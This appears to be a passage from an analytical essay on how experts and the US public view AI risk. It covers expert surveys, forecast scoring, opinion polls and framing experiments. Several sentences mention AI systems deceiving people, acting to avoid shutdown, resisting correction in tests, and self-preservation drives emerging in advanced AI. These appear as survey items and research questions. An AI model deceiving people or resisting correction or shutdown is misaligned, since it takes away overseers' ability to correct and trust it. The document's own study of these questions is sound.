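The large surveys measure how worried researchers are more than why they differ. Field (2025) investigated the reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

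Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field looked at which opinions went together and found two clusters. The first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", includes the beliefs that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37% agreed), that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%), and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated (43%). The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", includes the beliefs that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs (51%) and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%).

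Individual respondents do not fit neatly into these clusters of opinion. Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Holding both views is sensible, although public debate leaves little room for it.

The split also doesn't match the one between deflationary and inflationary framings. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, so these people were hoping for a very capable system. They disagreed with the other side mainly about control. The sample as a whole was cautious about capability, and only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI.

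Field also asked how well respondents knew the ideas behind the worry. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with almost any final goal to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. For scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figures were 23% and 58%. Respondents also had gaps in their own subject, with 41% having at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard statistical model.

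People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

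In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained why it is hard to give machines the right goals. Bill Joy warned mostly about technologies other than AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner told a vivid story about AI in the near future. The fourth passage, used as a comparison, was a Wired article about preventing malicious uses of AI, and it did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's story changed respondents' views about as little as the Wired article did.

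Field interprets this as a sign of settled worldviews that resist new arguments, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison between two groups of 22 can reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which would be a very large effect for a five-minute reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after helps somewhat, but could still miss a modest effect. Comparisons between professions are even less reliable. All nine of the safety researchers' average ratings are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered.

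### How to score a forecast

Surveys can establish what researchers believe, but learning who was right requires checking those beliefs against events. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happened, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it did not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

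Forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an event's true probability is p and someone forecasts f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when f equals p.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI specialists. According to its paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027. If the Navier–Stokes solution of 2026 counts as a yes, the 2040 forecast scores 0.16 and the 2027 forecast scores 0.81, because the median expert thought the event likely but expected it later. Forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with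 a quarter of the experts giving at least a 50% chance and another quarter giving 10% or less.

An earlier tournament produced similar misses. In 2022 the institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the experts had put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, which works out to Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. A single bad score might be bad luck, but a long run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance.

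### Eighteen months of surprises

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

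Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the other forecasters expected less. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had passed 50% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

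These errors are not fully independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and that Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, and anyone who had expected it to end would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so a dozen misses may reflect one large mistake. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and mostly reports how far off they were without calculating Brier scores.

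Forecasters have since raised their predictions of AI progress, though perhaps not by enough. One measure they use is the time horizon, developed by the research group METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026 the best system managed 1.5 hours at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. By Todd's account, AI had passed three hours before the end of April. The superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did, with AI completing eight-hour tasks by 2028 rather than 2030.

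People who follow AI closely and fear it have forecast near-term progress more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for that year from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

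| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

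The forecasters did less well on questions about risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risk in several areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by, but they are a reminder that skill at predicting test scores may not extend to other questions.

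Epoch AI found that, within this group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted about as well as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Which framing has predicted better?

"It's just autocomplete" contains no date or number, so nobody can score it directly. Only predictions based on a similar view can be scored, and those about what AI can do have been poor. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would soon make the kind of advance in mathematics that it made a year later. Todd recounts that the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

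A disagreement about AI's own forecasting ability turned out much the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites a podcast in which the election analyst Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably matched top human forecasters on its test.

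Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this result in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He objects that the human forecasts in the comparison are two years old and that the AI systems answer different questions. Hatch has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Even so, Cowen's forecast looks much closer than Silver's.

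Inflationary forecasts have failed too, particularly about cars and hospitals. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a handful of cars. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who popularised backpropagation, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still train radiologists. Mistakes in driving and radiology can kill, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such work to adopt AI slowly.

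Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, the scenario of very fast progress by Kokotajlo and co-authors. That makes it one of the more accurate forecasts, despite its reputation for extravagance. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

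It is too early to score the boldest predictions, and most specialists do not share them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the great majority of its forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. According to the institute's summary, *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outdoing every human software engineer and finding new cures for cancer. A slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant, got 28%, leaving about half for something in between. But a reader objected that the summary misreported the question. Good Judgment later made a similar complaint about another of the institute's blog posts, arguing in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report gave a very different picture from the short version. Forecasters' own publicity can evidently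 distort carefully worded forecasts.

On the narrow question of what AI systems can do within a year or two, people who expected rapid progress have been closer to the truth than people who expected little. A legislator who had assumed since early 2025 that company leaders' forecasts would come true, but up to a year late, would have been well prepared. Dismissing those forecasts as sales talk would have left the legislator badly prepared.

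### Test scores and social effects

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it proves the larger story, because forecasters have mostly predicted scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests rather than real jobs. Epoch AI makes this point about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which its forecasters were almost exactly right. The tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. A high score therefore doesn't show that AI can do the research by itself.

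This objection identifies a disagreement that benchmark forecasts cannot settle. Two people can agree about next year's scores but differ by decades about when AI will transform society, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. If both correctly predict the same FrontierMath score, the result does not help show whose timeline is right.

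Evidence from outside the tests is mixed. Revenue grew about twice as much as even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected, which suggests that customers find AI useful in practice. Most forecasters on the institute's panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and none has appeared, so anyone who took the inflationary framing to mean mass unemployment by 2026 was wrong.

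Social forecasts are also harder to word. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked in 2026 how likely it was that, by 2030, safety concerns would lead the United States, Britain or the European Union to block or limit the launch of an AI system. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median answer of 50%. Shortly after the survey closed, on June 12, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, so a forecaster who had confidently expected governments to step in would have received no credit for being right.

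### Why nobody can score a probability of extinction

In September 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, who saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high". Estimates of the risk by 2100 in the 2022 tournament ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the highest and lowest 5% of answers and seven answers of zero.

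The Brier score cannot settle which forecast of human extinction by 2100 is right. If humanity survives, a person who gave extinction a 37% chance will score 0.14, and a person who said one in a million will get a better score of almost exactly zero. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Any scores people can see will therefore favour the lowest forecast, whether or not the risk was real.

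The usual solution is a long series of forecasts, enough to check calibration. Suppose the true risk of a disaster is 5% each time, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 1%. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.0016 points per case, while chance moves the difference in any single case by about 0.017. Humanity has only one case, and it would take nearly 500 independent ones to distinguish the advantage clearly from chance.

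A good record on other questions is some reason to trust a person's estimate, but how much depends on whether the skill carries over. Alexander (2026) raises this problem about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now match the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but nobody yet knows how far that success extends to other kinds of question, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a given party won. Safety policy depends on conditional questions like this one, because a legislator needs to know how a law would change the risk. Once the law passes or fails, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

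Some of the disagreement is about how to classify catastrophes. In the institute's 2026 study of major risks, people who attributed a smaller share of catastrophic risk to AI often treated other dangers as largely separate from it, while those who attributed more thought AI would be involved in everything. People in the two groups might describe the same future war and still disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe, so a percentage alone doesn't fully show what each person believes.

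Forecasters can make their estimates easier to test by linking them to events that will come sooner. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million presumably also disagree about the next two years, for example about how often AI systems will resist correction in tests, or whether safeguards that work on today's models will fail on stronger ones. If they write down those expectations as probabilities, others can score them. The scores could show whose account of how AI behaves is wrong, though they won't establish the risk of extinction.

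## What opinion polls show about the public

Legislators answer to voters, few of whom follow forecasting tournaments. If most of the public accepted one of the two framings, polls would find one large group that thinks AI can do very little and another that expects it to save or destroy everyone. American pollsters have asked about AI often enough to check whether such groups exist.

### Where experts and the public differ

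Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some of the figures below come from a chapter of the same study, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

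| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally rather than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
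| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

The public and the experts are far apart on jobs and on the overall effect of AI, but not on bias or false information. Both worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much. Quoting only the first row can make the public look frightened and the experts calm, when the experts were just as worried about several harms that AI already causes.

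Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession. The mix of men and women affects the overall figure, since 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

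This disagreement does not mean that the public is mistaken. An AI researcher who expects to gain from AI and a translator who expects to lose from it may both be right, so the difference between 76% and 24% may partly reflect different prospects. On employment, a speaker at an AI conference may know little about labour markets. The experts might still be right about the next 20 years, but a poll can only show that the groups disagree.

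### Concern before and after the warnings of 2026

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and roughly half in 2023. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that it was still 50% in June 2025. Pew's latest survey, of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, found that 52% were more concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026).

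Nearly all of the increase had therefore happened by 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Over the next three years, AI improved enormously but the figure hardly changed. Perhaps people formed an opinion when they first encountered chatbots and kept it. The question also doesn't measure how worried people are, so someone who goes from slightly worried to terrified gives the same answer both times.

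Other surveys suggest that attitudes toward AI did get worse in 2026. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, Semafor reported. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

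Pollsters surveyed the public again after leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September. The starkest result came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", so 73% were at least somewhat concerned.

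The words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it could describe people who think the disaster is likely or people who think it is unlikely but terrible enough to worry about. An AI researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median answer in the surveys by AI Impacts, could honestly choose "somewhat concerned".

Similar wording had produced a similar result three years earlier. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* describes a 2023 poll of 1,001 registered voters, 76% of whom thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In April of that year, YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 adults and found that only 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The two 2023 polls differ by 30 points, far more than the voter poll differs from Quinnipiac's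 2026 poll. The 73% is therefore poor evidence that the September warnings frightened anybody.

Answers to questions about the pace of AI don't show a jump either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed on February 17–23 thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults the AP-NORC Center surveyed on September 24–28 thought AI was developing too quickly. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives were also much the same as in March. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) did report rising concern, based on a poll with The Economist on September 18–21. But data centres and job losses were also election issues that month,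 so a rise would not prove that the warnings caused it.

Americans' policy preferences were more moderate than one might expect from the 73% who were concerned about human survival. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026). Quinnipiac offered people four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. At least 43% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not choose "stop", even if everyone who chose it shared that concern (73 − 30 = 43).

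Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is more informative than the finding that 91% called guardrails important, because the question included a drawback. It didn't include the drawback President Trump emphasises, that China might gain an advantage, but that omission may not matter much. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt that way about competing with China.

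Support for drastic measures can depend on the alternatives offered. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, AIPI (2026), a think tank that favours stronger AI rules, found that 57% supported banning local data centres. When respondents could choose standards instead, support for a ban fell to 38%. Only 6% wanted to allow the centres with no AI rules.

### A growing gap between the parties

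For several years Republicans and Democrats gave pollsters nearly the same answers about AI. In the 2023 voter poll, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could threaten human existence. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 and found that support for a pause in some AI research did not vary with politics. In 2025 Pew still found the two parties about equally concerned about AI in daily life. In the Cobb County Courier article *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, political scientists who ran a national poll that April also described both parties as wary of AI.

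By the autumn of 2026, liberals and Democrats were more worried about AI than conservatives and Republicans. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the September poll by YouGov and The Economist, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

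Conservatives hardly moved, so the two parties did not move to opposite extremes. YouGov's figures can't show whether individual liberals changed their minds or whether worried people became more likely to call themselves liberal.

Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026, the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. One likely cause is the change of president. Some people probably answered according to whether their party was in power, but others may have been reacting to policy. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that Trump's opposition to regulating AI was frustrating. Someone could object to that policy under a president of either party.

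The parties still agree on some aims. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differ more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. A bill about human control could therefore attract voters from both parties, though perhaps not if its sponsors presented it as a judgment on Trump.

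Democrats and Republicans also seem to differ on how much AI will matter. In a poll by YouGov and The Economist that ended on June 1, 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to affect their lives a great deal or somewhat, and less likely to expect little or no effect (YouGov, 2026). If that difference grows, the deflationary framing could become associated with one party and fear of AI with the other, though there is little evidence of this so far.

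### Two camps or mixed opinions

The same June poll is the simplest evidence that most people hold neither extreme view. Nineteen percent expected AI to affect their lives a great deal, 33% expected some effect, 26% expected a little, and 12% expected none.

People associate AI with chatbots more than with science fiction. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, but this experience has not made people dismiss AI or embrace it. More people think chatbots help their productivity than hurt it (30% against 5%), but more also expect AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years than good (40% against 16%).

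Another 31% in that survey expected AI's good and bad effects on society to be equal. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% chose harm and 34% good. The questions differ in other ways too, but a poll with only two answers pushes people with mixed opinions to choose a side.

Many people have both hopes and fears about AI. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 65.9% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity "push beyond its current limits", and 64.4% agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. These figures add up to 130.3%, so at least 30% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

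Beliefs about what AI can do are patchier. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, quizzed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid a shutdown. The group has an interest in which abilities the quiz covers, so the scores are a rough guide at best. Still, AI systems demonstrably can deceive people, and believing otherwise is a mistake that matters for safety policy.

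The public's views on how fast AI is progressing are equally hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute reports that 49% of respondents in the same survey expected expert-level AI within two years, much sooner than most specialists expected when AI Impacts surveyed them. But Todd found that when forecasters asked the public about particular tests, people underestimated progress even more than AI experts did. A respondent who already trusts ChatGPT's medical advice may think "expert-level AI" has nearly arrived without expecting AI to solve research mathematics. A broad phrase in a survey question can therefore make people look more convinced of AI's power than their specific predictions suggest.

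Public concern about AI covers several different worries. The research group Clearer Thinking asked about 16 of them and found that people cared least about whether AI itself might suffer. Traits such as age, sex and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern. Other polls find large differences between age groups, but in opposite directions, evidently because they ask about different worries. In AIPI's poll, concern rose from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those 65 and over. In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

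### How much voters care

People can believe that AI might end humanity and still vote on other issues. In May and June 2026, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. So at least roughly a fifth of voters thought extinction was likely without ranking AI that high. Some may not have meant their answer very seriously. Others may have thought the danger was distant or doubted that politicians could do anything about it.

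Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters, published on September 29 as *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Voters did not have to weigh AI against other issues, so this figure does not show how much AI would affect their votes. In the same poll, Democrats led 42% to 29% as the party better able to handle AI. AP-NORC found almost no lead that week, 23% to 21%, with 39% trusting neither party. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered it, which probably pushed many undecided voters into naming a party. That the list of answers could matter this much suggests that many people do not have firm opinions on the question.

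Weak opinions can become strong quickly. The Argument's pollsters compared AI to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the AI results for the magazine, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter as much to voters. If so, legislators who wait for AI to rank higher in polls may have to write the rules during a crisis.

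## Experiments that change how AI is described

Polls record what people think about AI, but not whether the way it was described to them shaped their views. People who read about AI causing human extinction every week differ in many other ways from people who never do. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the texts.

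The best-known claim to get this treatment is the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI causes today.

### The argument that extinction is a distraction

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial asking people to talk about the risks of today's AI instead of a future doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that focusing entirely on these threats to humanity's survival "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

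Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered statements like these from the press and reconstructed the argument behind them. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate policy debates while recommending self-regulation. It also supposedly helps AI companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet, leaving less effort for misinformation, privacy and bias. Some critics also suspect the motives of people who issue the warnings. Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by some of the people who invest heavily in AI companies.

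Another version of the argument concerns poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important danger. It quotes the charge that these countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate modern chatbots. It also cites Britain's House of Lords, which did not rule out a catastrophe but warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers.

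### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each participant read either nothing or five headlines with their opening lines, which were all about AI catastrophe, all about present harms such as bias, or all about benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

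Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one. In the first experiment, people who read them rated this capability 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than people who read nothing. In the third, the difference was 0.25 points. Readers of the headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller difference could be due to chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

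One result pointed towards distraction, but it did not replicate. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four tests would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed significance. The larger third experiment repeated the test and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

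In a University of Zurich statement about the finding, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not by itself make people less alert to current ones.

### Distraction in agendas and budgets

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves much of the hypothesis untested. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but committees and foundations have to divide limited hearing time and grant money among subjects. Talk of catastrophe could therefore still affect which subjects reach the political agenda, where research money goes, whose expertise counts and what regulators examine.

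The choice of comparison group also matters. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about a biased hiring program, so a control group that reads no headlines is a poor substitute for readers who would otherwise have seen the hiring story.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional version of the argument by asking whether each supposed effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT more simply explains both the funding and the fear. AI executives do have a lot of influence over policy, as tobacco and energy executives did, but those executives mostly used it to play dangers down. A company that frightened legislators on purpose would risk stricter rules. As for politicians, California's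 governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

Even if all four effects were real, the conclusion would follow only if attention to one danger had to take attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues think it often doesn't, because rules made for present harms may also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may be a priority for someone worried about today's systems but nearly useless to someone worried about loss of control.

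Their case also has a weakness, because the steady or growing interest in AI ethics that they cite shows only that people did not forget about present harms. It doesn't show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Interest in both subjects could grow even if one drew attention that would otherwise have gone to the other. One of the paper's co-authors also works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.

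Hoes and Gilardi's work suggests that distraction is unlikely in individuals. Distraction in institutions is harder to test because researchers cannot randomly assign agendas to parliaments.

### "Thinks" or "computes"

Some critics of AI hype object to everyday wording more than to stories of doom. They argue that if journalists write that a model "thinks", or call its errors "hallucinations", readers may credit it with a mind and overestimate what it can do. Research on metaphor gives some reason to expect this. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites decades of psychological research in which metaphors for subjects such as crime and illness changed people's behaviour without their noticing.

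In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms affects trust. They showed 954 people pairs of invented products, such as two systems for legal advice, and asked which they trusted more. In each pair, one randomly chosen product had a human-like description and the other a plain one. When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%, which is too close to half to count as a preference. Human-like wording did increase trust in recommendation systems and personal assistants. The result is unlikely to reflect a wish to defend such wording, because one of the researchers was Emily Bender, a prominent critic of it and co-author of the "stochastic parrot" paper.

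Those descriptions were less than 80 words long. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States seven or eight pages of real articles about language models or recommendation systems, edited into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether people might lose control of AI and whether AI would match human doctors within 10 to 20 years.

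The researchers then calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

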